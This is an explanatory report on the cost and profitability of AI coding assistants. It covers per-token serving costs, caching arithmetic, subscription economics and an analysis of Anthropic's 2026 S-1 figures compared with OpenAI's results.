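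For a while, buyers were surprisingly loyal to expensive models. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, but in December 2025 they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories had 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Their absolute use had kept rising, but total use had grown faster. For example, if a group's share falls from 75% to 23% with no fall in its use, total use must have more than tripled.

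However, OpenRouter's customers switch unusually quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, and notes that the data don't include large enterprises with negotiated contracts. The data are relevant to coding because coding agents are among the marketplace's largest applications, but a bank that has spent months approving one assistant will probably switch more slowly.

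Data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, support this. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms did over 90% of their work on one model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were only trying out the others. Azure offered few widely used models besides OpenAI's at the time, so some of this loyalty may reflect a lack of choice.

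Individual developers can leave more easily, and price matters to them. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 361 reviews of assistants for a popular code editor and found that users favoured free tools. However, reviewers are not a random sample of users, and the study predates the agents that now account for the largest bills.

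Large firms may be able to use the best model for some work and a cheaper one for the rest. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, has called for an "intermediary layer" that would send each request to either a frontier model or a cheaper one. Suppose the invented firm could move half of its $2,000 of monthly use to a model that costs 90% less. If the cheaper model did that work equally well, the bill would fall to $1,100 and the firm would gain $900 a month. The expensive model's maker would lose half its revenue from the firm, even though the firm's developers used as much AI as before.

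## What does it cost to serve a coding assistant?

Providers publish their prices but seldom their computing costs, so outsiders estimate the cost of a token from chip rental prices, what other companies charge to run similar models, and company accounts. Anthropic's cost is probably between about a tenth and a little over half of its list price. Anywhere in that range, a developer with average use costs less to serve than a $200 subscription brings in, while the heaviest users cost more.

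### From a chip-hour to a million tokens

Language models run on specialised chips, which providers buy or rent. An hour of a chip costs about the same whether the chip is busy or idle. The cost of a token therefore depends on the rent, the chip's speed and its utilisation, the share of its capacity that customers use:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second at full load × utilisation × 3,600).

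Kobrosly, writing on a personal website, worked this out for the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that rents for $1.49 to $3.90 an hour. At 60% utilisation, an H100 running a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) writes about 1,987 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour. Kobrosly's result is $0.34 per million tokens written, which implies a rent of about $2.43 an hour. Other rents and rates of utilisation change it a great deal:

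| Rent per chip-hour | 30% utilisation | 60% utilisation | 90% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.49 | $0.42 | $0.21 | $0.14 |
| $2.43 | $0.68 | $0.34 | $0.23 |
| $3.90 | $1.09 | $0.55 | $0.36 |

These figures are lower bounds. Kobrosly estimates that running models like Anthropic's Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o actually costs a provider about $1.50 per million tokens written, more than four times the $0.34. Limited memory is probably part of the reason. Even at one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, which leaves little room for customers' conversations.

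### Why writing costs more than reading

A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to reload the model's parameters from memory. When the model reads, all the text is already there, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it loads the parameters. Anthropic charges five times as much for a token written as for a token read.

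*Inference economics of language models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the time for each step into arithmetic, moving data from memory, sending data between chips and fixed delays. An H100 chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so it can do that about 42 times a second. If the model filled the memory and the chip served one person, it would generate about 42 tokens a second. At $2.43 an hour for the chip, a million tokens would cost about $16.

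Providers reduce this cost by batching. Once the chip has loaded the parameters, it can use them to compute the next token for many users at once. At 42 loads a second, producing Kobrosly's 1,987 tokens a second would take a batch of about 47 conversations. Sharing the chip among them lowers the $16 to $0.34.

Batch size is limited because each added user requires more computation and each conversation takes up its own memory. An agent's long conversation needs far more memory than a short question, so fewer long conversations fit on a chip. A cost estimate based on short chats is therefore too low for coding agents.

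Larger batches also make each user wait longer, and customers pay more for faster answers. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a million tokens written by Opus 5.5 cost $20 at normal speed, $10 if the customer can wait for the answer and $40 in a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. These are prices, not costs, but they fit Epoch AI's finding that faster serving costs more. Some techniques improve the trade-off. In speculative decoding, for example, a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once, which according to Epoch AI can double the speed at no extra cost.

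### A session of fifty calls

Because an agent resends its whole conversation with every call to the model, its reading adds up quickly. Suppose an agent starts with 11,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of commands and results. By the 50th call it is sending 109,000 tokens. If the conversation starts with s tokens and grows by d at each step, then over n calls the model reads

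n × s + d × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 tokens.

Here the total is 3 million tokens, an average of 60,000 per call, although the conversation never contains more than about 109,000. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so the model would read 11 million tokens in a session of 100 calls, almost four times as many.

Suppose the model also writes 600 tokens per call, or 30,000 in total. Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so reading costs $15.00 and writing costs $0.75. The session costs $15.75, and 95% of that is for reading text, most of which the model has read before.

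Prompt caching, which avoids processing the same text again, removes most of this cost. On most of its models, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text read from the cache. If 86% of the input comes from the cache, the bill is $4.14, of which $1.29 is for cached input, $2.10 for the remaining input and $0.75 for output.

A perfect cache would do better, since only 3.6% of the tokens in this session are new. But caches expire after five minutes by default for customers who pay by the token, and after an hour for subscribers within their plan's limits. If a developer who pays by the token pauses for more than five minutes near the end of the session, the model has to process all 109,000 tokens again on the next call. With Opus 5.5 that costs about $0.55, compared with $0.02 from the cache.

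Storing text in the five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the normal reading price. The last column below applies that price to all uncached text.

| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | No caching | 86% cached | 86% cached, with storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $15.75 | $4.14 | $4.67 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $6.30 | $1.40 | $1.61 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $12.60 | $2.80 | $3.22 |
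| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $25.20 | $5.08 | $5.92 |

Anthropic has cut the price of cached text more than its other prices. *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $0.20 per million cached tokens, which is the same as for Opus 5.5 and a fortieth of Fable 5.2's normal reading price. Fable 5.2 therefore costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 without caching but only 84% more with it.

The example's largest omission is thinking, the text that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic charges for thinking as it does for the model's other writing, and the default limit can be tens of thousands of tokens per call. If Opus 5.5 wrote 5,000 thinking tokens on each of the 50 calls, the bill would rise by $5.00, from $3.22 to $8.22. The example also leaves out web searches, which cost a cent each, and additional agents. Anthropic says a team of agents uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session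 when the agents plan their work before starting.

In Anthropic's own, much cheaper example, an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, or $0.43 with caching, including $0.08 for running the session on Anthropic's servers. But that session uses only 50,000 input tokens in total, fewer than one average call in the session above. Neither example is a measured average. Companies spend $13 per developer on an active day, which would buy about four of the 50-call sessions at $3.22 each.

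### What Anthropic pays for a token

The bills above use Anthropic's list prices. Alderson, in *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic $5k per Claude Code user*, estimated the company's underlying cost from the prices of open-weight models, which any company can download and run. One such model, the Chinese Kimi K2.5, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Hosts charged $0.45 per million tokens read and $2.25 per million written, both 9% of Anthropic's prices for Opus 4.6, and 14% of its price for cached text. At those prices the 50-call session would cost $0.44 instead of $4.14.

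Many hosts compete at about the same price, and Alderson finds it hard to believe that they all lose money, so their price should at least cover the cost of computing. The comparison with Opus is the weak point, because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models. Alderson assumed that Opus 4.6 was about as large as Kimi K2.5 or Qwen 3.5, two large Chinese models. If Opus used three times as many parameters for each token, the cost might be nearer 30% of list price.

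DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published figures for its own service in March 2025. Over 24 hours it used an average of 1,814 chips, which at an assumed $2 an hour each cost $87,072. Charging the full price of its R1 model for every token would have brought in $562,027, so computing came to 15% of list price. DeepSeek called the resulting profit margin theoretical, because much of the use was free or discounted. It also counted chips only while they were serving customers. Paying all day for the number it needed at the busiest time would have raised the share to 19%. The figures are too old to show what it costs to serve a token in late 2026. But R1 was far cheaper than Anthropic's models, so the figures support Alderson's assumption that a low price can still cover the cost.

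Kobrosly's estimate of $1.50 per million output tokens for a model like Sonnet is also a tenth of the list price, since Anthropic charged $15 for Sonnet 4. Neither author could see what a closed model costs to run, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

Company accounts put an upper limit on the cost of serving customers. Sacra's ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute spending was 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, so serving customers took at most 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. The actual share was lower, because compute spending also covers training and research. As a share of list price, the cost was lower still, because some customers pay less than list price. This limit is an average across all of Anthropic's products, and coding could cost more or less.

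Like computing costs, an AI company's payments to the marketplaces that sell its products rise with sales. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. Anthropic may keep noticeably less from those sales than an estimate based on chip costs alone would suggest.

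### Can a $200 plan use $5,000 of computing?

The best-known claim about serving costs comes from a Forbes article of early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, Forbes cited an internal estimate by Cursor, a Claude Code competitor, that Anthropic's $200 monthly plan "could use" up to $2,000 of compute in 2025. A different person, who had seen analyses of the company's spending, said the plan was now "able to consume" about $5,000. Both phrases describe the most a subscriber could use, but people shared the $5,000 figure as proof that Anthropic was losing huge sums on its subscribers.

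Alderson replied that the sources had probably confused list price with cost. Cursor had to pay Anthropic's list price or close to it, so $5,000 could be Cursor's cost without being Anthropic's. If Anthropic's costs were a tenth of list price, a subscriber who used $5,000 worth of tokens would cost it $500, and it would lose $300 a month instead of $4,800.

Alderson checked whether a heavy user could reach $5,000 a month at list price, based on someone who reported using 150 to 200 million tokens a day. The check assumed that the model read 90% of those tokens, 95% of them from the cache, and wrote the other 10%. Those assumptions give about $470 to $630 a day, or $14,000 to $19,000 over a month of daily use, far more than $5,000. But 10% is a high share for an agent to write. If it wrote only 1%, as in the 50-call session, the monthly total would be $4,400 to $5,800, so $5,000 at list price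 is plausible for extreme use.

Anthropic's monthly profit or loss on a subscriber depends on how much they use the assistant and what that use actually costs to serve. The table shows the figures for a $200 plan.

| Subscriber's use at list price | Cost is 10% of list price | Cost is 25% | Cost is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | +$180 | +$150 | +$100 |
| $1,000 | +$100 | −$50 | −$300 |
| $2,500 | −$50 | −$425 | −$1,050 |
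| $5,000 | −$300 | −$1,050 | −$2,300 |

Most subscribers are probably near the top of the table. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits, it said they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. The average company developer uses $150 to $250 worth of Claude Code a month at list price. Flat-rate subscribers, who don't pay for each token, may use more.

Suppose 5% of subscribers use $5,000 a month at list price and the rest use $500. Average use is then $725, and the plan makes money if serving costs less than 28% of list price. At Alderson's figure of 10%, it would be very profitable, but at 50% Anthropic would lose $163 per subscriber a month. The cost estimates are too imprecise to establish whether Anthropic's cost is below 28%, and it has not published how use is distributed among its subscribers.

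*Anthropic Is Bleeding Out*, an article in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, argues that Anthropic was very likely losing money on every Claude Code customer, in some cases thousands of dollars. It relies on screenshots from ccusage, a program that estimates what a user's tokens would cost at list price. The article concedes that people who chose to post their figures are not a representative sample, and that Anthropic may serve tokens more efficiently than outsiders can see. Those concessions undermine the conclusion, because the screenshots show only that some customers used tokens with a list price far above what they paid.

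The $5,000 figure makes more sense if Anthropic is short of chips. A subscriber's extra session costs Anthropic little more than electricity when it has spare chips, but when all of them are busy, the session may displace a customer who would have paid list price, and Anthropic then gives up the full $5,000. Capacity seems to have been scarce in autumn 2026, since Anthropic paid for $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices in the third quarter. But Anthropic could slow down or limit subscribers at busy times, so it would normally lose less than $5,000 in sales.

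Anthropic used to sell businesses fixed-price seats at $40 or $200, but it now charges them separately for tokens. *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, by the market research firm Forrester, explains that the fixed-price seats worked only while most people used a small part of what they had paid for.

Individuals can still buy flat-rate plans. According to Anthropic, its current $200 plan, Ultra, includes $200 of API credits a month on top of a weekly allowance. If those credits cost Anthropic their face value, a subscriber who spent them all would leave none of the fee to cover the allowance. The offer suggests that tokens cost Anthropic much less than list price, although the company may also expect many credits to go unused or accept a loss to attract developers.

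Usage-based billing has no such ceiling. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes three developers who ran about 100 of OpenAI's Codex agents at once to review every change to their project. Their API bill for 30 days was $1,305,089, or about $435,000 per developer, which is 87 times the disputed $5,000. At list price, the bill was revenue for OpenAI.

### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

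Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks. Most of a fall that large must reflect lower costs from better chips, smaller models and more efficient software, rather than thinner margins, because hosts of open-weight models have little margin to cut.

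Anthropic's Opus models show the same trend in coding. Opus 4, released in May 2025, cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* reported that Anthropic cut these prices to $5 and $25 that November, and attributed the cut to competition. With caching and storage, the 50-call session would have cost $14.00 on Opus 4, $4.67 after the cut and $3.22 on Opus 5.5.

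That fall is overstated, because newer models use smaller tokens. Anthropic warns that models from Opus 4.7 onwards may divide the same text into up to 35% more tokens. At worst, the $3.22 session would cost $4.34, and the saving since Opus 4 would be 69% instead of 77%.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* attributes the model's 40% lower cost per task to both lower prices and fewer tokens. For the 50-call session, the lower prices alone cut the cost by 31%, so the model would have to use about 13% fewer tokens to reach 40%. If 96% of the input tokens were read from the cache, the lower prices would explain almost all of the 40%. Customers with long, well-cached sessions may therefore save more than those with short ones, even if the model does the same amount of work for both.

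Meanwhile, the best models have moved into a higher price tier. Willison notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that both companies released frontier models at higher API prices in April 2026. Fable 5, which followed, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus. The 50-call session would have cost $9.33 on Fable 5 and costs $5.92 on Fable 5.2. A developer who always chose Anthropic's most capable public model would still pay less for this session than in mid-2025.

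But developers use more tokens as agents become able to work for longer, because the agents make more calls and each call includes a longer conversation. The fall from $14.00 to $3.22 disappears once a task takes 4.4 times as many tokens, and a team of agents can use seven times as many.

Actual spending per developer has gone up. Alderson, writing when Opus 4.6 was current, quoted Anthropic's figures for Claude Code as about $6 per developer per day, with 90% of developers below $12. Anthropic's later figures for companies are $13 per day, with 90% below $30. The two sets may not cover the same kinds of customer, and part of the increase may come from a switch to Fable. Still, average use at list price seems to have roughly doubled within the year, so tokens per developer must have risen faster than prices fell. The averages don't show how much of the rise in tokens comes from longer tasks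 and how much from more tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this kind of spending is a lasting burden, because a company pays for training once but for inference every time somebody uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* counters that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. This is convincing for a task that stays the same, such as fixing a simple bug, but less convincing for coding as a whole, because developers have so far responded to cheaper tokens by giving agents harder and longer work.

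A price per token also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* proposes measuring the expected cost of a correct answer instead, and finds that for complex quantitative problems the lowest available cost has roughly halved every few months. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a correct answer costs c ÷ p on average. Suppose Opus 5.5 completes a task in 80% of sessions at $3.22 a session, and Sonnet 5.5 in 50% at $1.61. Sonnet would still be cheaper per completed task, at $3.22 compared with $4.03 for Opus.

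A developer also has to check each attempt. If that takes 15 minutes at $100 an hour, it adds $25 per attempt, and a completed task then costs $35 with Opus and $53 with Sonnet. In this example, Anthropic could charge over five times its current price for Opus before Sonnet became cheaper per completed task, even if the cost of serving both models stayed the same.

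## Do the companies that make the models profit from coding?

An average developer costs Anthropic less to serve than the developer's employer pays, but a company that makes models also has to pay for training, research, staff and sales. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show that its customers as a group pay more than it spends on computing to serve them. After its other expenses, it made an operating profit in the second quarter and operating losses in the first and third. OpenAI lost far more relative to its revenue. Neither company publishes separate results for coding, so outsiders can only work out limits on what coding earns.

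### Anthropic's accounts

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, covered the months up to June. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter. The table uses figures from these filings as reported by Rijo, 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures, and the split of compute between those two quarters is approximate.

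| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| All other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue left after compute | 28% | 52% | 42% |

No auditor has checked the interim figures yet. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 382% higher than in the same quarter of 2025, which puts the earlier figure at about $2.0 billion. Revenue in that earlier quarter was $1.4 billion, so compute spending fell from almost $1.50 for each dollar of revenue to 58 cents a year later.

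### What is left after serving customers

Those 58 cents also paid for training and research, so the margin after paying only for customers' computing was above 42%. If a share s of compute serves customers, then

margin after serving compute = 1 − s × (compute ÷ revenue).

| Share of compute that serves customers | Margin, second quarter | Margin, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 42% |
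| 75% | 64% | 56% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 25% | 88% | 85% |

The drop from 52% to 42% therefore doesn't prove that customers became less profitable. If Anthropic did more training in the third quarter, and the share of compute spending that went to serving customers fell from 75% to 62%, the margin on serving them was 64% in both quarters.

This margin is still not a gross margin, because it leaves out other direct costs of serving customers. The largest is probably the fees of the cloud marketplaces, which handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If the marketplaces kept 20% of what their customers paid and handled 45% of sales, their fees would take 9% of Anthropic's revenue. The third-quarter gross margin would then be above 42% only if at least 15% of compute went to something other than serving customers. That seems likely,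 since Anthropic trains some of the world's largest models, but it is an assumption.

PitchBook's June estimate of about 44% for the second-quarter gross margin was probably too low. After subtracting all compute, including training, 52% of revenue was left. Gross margin doesn't subtract training compute, so the estimate can be right only if other direct costs exceeded the cost of training compute by about 8% of revenue.

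Excluding a $2.0 billion charge for charitable donations, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter covered all its operating costs, with 8% to spare. So customers paid enough to cover the cost of serving them, even if that cost includes all salaries, marketing and training. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about training or fees.

### Coding and the rest of the business

A company's average margin can hide large differences between products. Suppose coding brings in 60% of revenue and the overall margin, after paying for the compute used to serve customers, is 56%. That would be consistent with a margin of 40% on coding and 80% on everything else, or 70% on coding and 35% on everything else.

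If coding provided more than 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, it covered its computing costs, even if every chip the company paid for served only coding customers. If its share was smaller, coding could have lost money, but only if training and other products used very little compute. A loss on coding as a whole is therefore unlikely, though its margin could be well below the company's average.

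The accounts give less reason to think that flat-rate subscriptions are profitable. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who paid by the token, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Suppose subscriptions provided 20% of third-quarter revenue, or $3.4 billion, and token customers provided the other $13.6 billion. Suppose also that serving the token customers cost a quarter of what they paid, or $3.4 billion, and that 75% of all computing costs, or $7.4 billion, went to serving customers of both kinds. Serving subscribers would then have cost the remaining $4.0 billion, which is $0.6 billion more than they paid.

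Subscriptions would make a healthy profit under other numbers that fit the accounts equally well. The company's totals don't show whether the $200 plans lose money, because profits on metered use could easily cover losses on subscriptions. The company could even benefit from such losses if developers who start with a cheap personal plan later persuade their employers to pay by the token.

### Why the profit disappeared in the third quarter

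Anthropic's operating costs rose by $6.9 billion between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. The company attributes the resulting loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

Short-term compute made up about half of all compute spending in the quarter. Anthropic says that it "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under contracts lasting several years, but "significantly more" could cover a wide range. If the premium was 25%, this short-term compute would have cost $4.0 billion under long contracts, $1.0 billion less than Anthropic paid. A 13% premium would be enough to explain the whole $567 million operating loss. At 50%, the saving would have been $1.7 billion, and 52% of revenue would have been left after compute, the same as in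 the second quarter.

Only the premium within the $5.0 billion could be a one-off expense, because Anthropic needed the computing and would have had to pay something for it anyway. To avoid the premium, Anthropic has signed long contracts that it must pay for even if customers leave, and its commitments now total about $895.4 billion.

The donation charge is non-cash, meaning Anthropic recorded a cost without paying out money in the quarter. Shareholders may still bear it, for instance if the company gives away shares, but it is unrelated to the cost of serving or improving a coding assistant. Without it, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of $1.4 billion.

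Anthropic also publishes an "adjusted" operating margin, which leaves out donations, legal settlements and the shares it gives employees as pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. But the adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

Leaving out the donations makes sense when judging whether selling AI is profitable, but leaving out share-based pay is harder to defend, because engineers who received no shares would want higher salaries. For the third quarter, 8% is therefore a better estimate of the underlying operating margin than the adjusted 15% or the reported −3%.

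Lower prices had a smaller effect. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. If customers had used just as many tokens at the old prices, 44% of revenue would have been left after compute, instead of 42%. They would probably have used fewer, so the real difference was probably smaller. Most of the ten-point fall came from compute spending, which rose by 78% while revenue rose by 47%.

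### A net loss of $104 billion

Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to whether coding assistants are profitable. Over the first nine months of 2026, the company had an operating loss of $1.26 billion and a net loss of $104 billion. Net loss includes gains and losses on a company's financing, and *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that most of this loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and derivatives.

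A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million and may exchange the loan for 10 million shares, each worth $10. If the shares rise to $40, the right to those shares is worth $400 million. A company that records its notes at current value must then show a debt of $400 million and a loss of $300 million, although it has paid out no money. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they now own a smaller part of the company.

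Anthropic recorded large losses on the notes in 2026 because investors thought the company was worth much more. These losses account for $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year.

### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but the technology writer Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

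Anthropic's finances were no better in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that put the company's revenue at nearly $4.6 billion and its operating loss at more than $8 billion. The two companies' results diverged in 2026. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

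| | Revenue | Operating result | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | loss of over $8 billion | below −170% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | −160% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, adjusted | $17.0 billion | +$2.5 billion | +15% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026, adjusted | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109% |

The companies may adjust their results differently, but that could not plausibly close a gap of more than 120 percentage points.

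OpenAI's losses are weak evidence about whether coding is profitable. The company also runs ChatGPT for a huge number of people who pay nothing, and it spends heavily on research. Codex could earn a good margin inside a company that loses money overall, or it could be one of the causes of the loss. The comparison does show that a model maker's revenue can grow rapidly without bringing it close to profit. OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled in a year, and it still spent more than two dollars for each dollar it received.

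### Whose revenue is a sale through a partner?

Comparisons between the two companies also depend on how they count sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude on Amazon's marketplace, Amazon keeps $20, and serving the customer costs Anthropic $40 in computing. Under gross accounting, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and count Amazon's $20 as a cost. Under net accounting, it would record $80 of revenue. It keeps $40 either way, which is 40% of revenue under gross accounting and 50% under net.

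Under American accounting rules, the method depends on whether the seller controls the service before the customer receives it, so companies can't simply pick the more flattering one. A seller that controls the service is the "principal" and counts the full price as revenue. One that only helps someone else make the sale is an "agent" and counts only its own share. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and investors would examine this classification closely.

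How a company counts its partners' sales can greatly change its reported revenue. In September 2026, many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, had reached $70 billion. In October, Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. By OpenAI's usual method, it was about $50 billion. Comparing that $50 billion directly with Anthropic's revenue would exaggerate Anthropic's lead.

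Gross accounting also makes Anthropic's compute costs look smaller relative to its revenue. With the invented 20% fee on 45% of sales, net accounting would reduce third-quarter revenue to $15.4 billion and leave 36% of it after compute costs instead of 42%. The operating loss would still be $567 million. If counting partners' sales in full raised OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 40%, as it did the annualized figure, its adjusted margin would improve from −109% to −78%, but it would still have lost $10.9 billion. Profits in dollars don't depend on the accounting method, so arguments about whether a company makes money should start from them.

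### Which disagreements the accounts settle

Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, argued on 30 September, almost four weeks before the public filing, that Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly because it was "selling compute at a loss". He argued that its costs were growing even faster. He also thought the company was feeding the press stories of profit that it would not put in writing, and for this he linked to Zitron, whose newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, had earlier argued that Anthropic lost money on Claude Code customers.

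Gruber's suspicion was reasonable for 2025, the year his figures covered. Anthropic spent about $13 billion that year and earned less than $5 billion. In the first nine months, it spent about $4.4 billion on compute and had revenue of $2.5 billion. These figures don't show whether customers' payments covered the cost of the computing they used.

The 2026 figures contradict most of Zitron's factual claims. Anthropic had operating costs of $34.5 billion and revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months, whereas its costs had previously been almost three times its revenue. Its revenue exceeded all its compute spending, including training, so it was not selling compute at a loss on average. It also reported the second-quarter profit in a document for which it is legally responsible. The accounts don't disprove Zitron's narrower claim about heavy subscribers, because they don't separate subscriptions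 from metered sales.

Gruber's worry about dependence on a few big customers who could leave also still applies. Nolan adds another risk to revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Six percent of third-quarter revenue is about $1.0 billion. Losing that much could matter to a company so close to break-even, although Anthropic would no longer have to pay to serve those customers.

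Favourable readers of the prospectus sometimes overstated Anthropic's profitability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, stated that "Anthropic is profitable", citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion from operations in the first half of the year. Anthropic did have that cash flow, but it also had an operating loss of $693 million in the same six months. Part of the difference comes from share-based pay and other non-cash costs, and the rest may come from interest, depreciation or the timing of payments. Five days after he wrote, the amended filing showed another operating loss. According to MarketWatch, the second quarter was the company's only profitable one out of seven.

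Mowshowitz had a better argument, which was that Anthropic had used up little cash since its founding. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used about $10 billion. That is small for a company with $17 billion of revenue in a single quarter, and hard to reconcile with the claim that it gives away computing to grow.

Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, was more careful. He called the company's position surprisingly good because of its cash and its first operating profit, but warned that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products might be close to saturation. In that case, the company could struggle to pay for the compute it has ordered. His warning is consistent with much of what worries Gruber, but they disagree about how likely growth is to continue, which can't be determined from past income statements.

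### Is training a cost of staying in business?

The remaining dispute is about training. People who think model makers have a good business often look at each model separately. Suppose a company spends $2 billion to train a model, which then earns $5 billion, after serving costs, over the next six months. The model has made a profit of $3 billion. But during those six months the company spends $6 billion to train a better one, so it reports a loss of $1 billion for the period. On this view the loss is an investment, like a shop chain's spending on new branches.

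The analogy works only if the next model earns more than the one before it. If rivals release something just as good and the new model also brings in $5 billion, the $6 billion spent on training it has only kept the company's existing customers. Training is then like the rent on the old shops, a cost the company has to keep paying.

There is good evidence that at least part of the cost of developing new models is like rent. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. This figure somewhat exaggerates the need for new models, because customers move to the latest Claude model whenever it replaces an older one, and many would have kept paying for the old one if nothing better existed. But OpenAI and Google would have offered them something better. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its prospectus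 that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research.

Mowshowitz also blames the third quarter's slower growth partly on Anthropic models that users disliked, while OpenAI's were impressive. Revenue still grew by 47%, so a few disappointing releases don't drive customers away at once. But Anthropic never stopped training new models, and nobody knows how quickly its revenue would fall if it did.

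The estimate of profit depends considerably on which view is taken. The table assumes that training and research used 40% of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter, at a cost of $3.9 billion. It leaves out the donation charge and shows what the operating profit would have been if Anthropic had spent only what it needed to keep its present revenue.

| Share of training compute needed to keep present revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
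|---|---|---|
| All | $1.4 billion | 8% |
| Half | $3.4 billion | 20% |
| None | $5.4 billion | 32% |

The top row is the reported result without the donations, because Anthropic's operating costs already include its spending on training. The operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and the 8% margin in the third were both calculated after training costs, so those costs don't need to be subtracted again.

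The sceptical case therefore depends on how fast training costs will rise, rather than on past training costs. Williams warns only that growth might slow further. But if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and competition still forced Anthropic to spend more on training, a 36% increase in that spending would use up the whole $1.4 billion.

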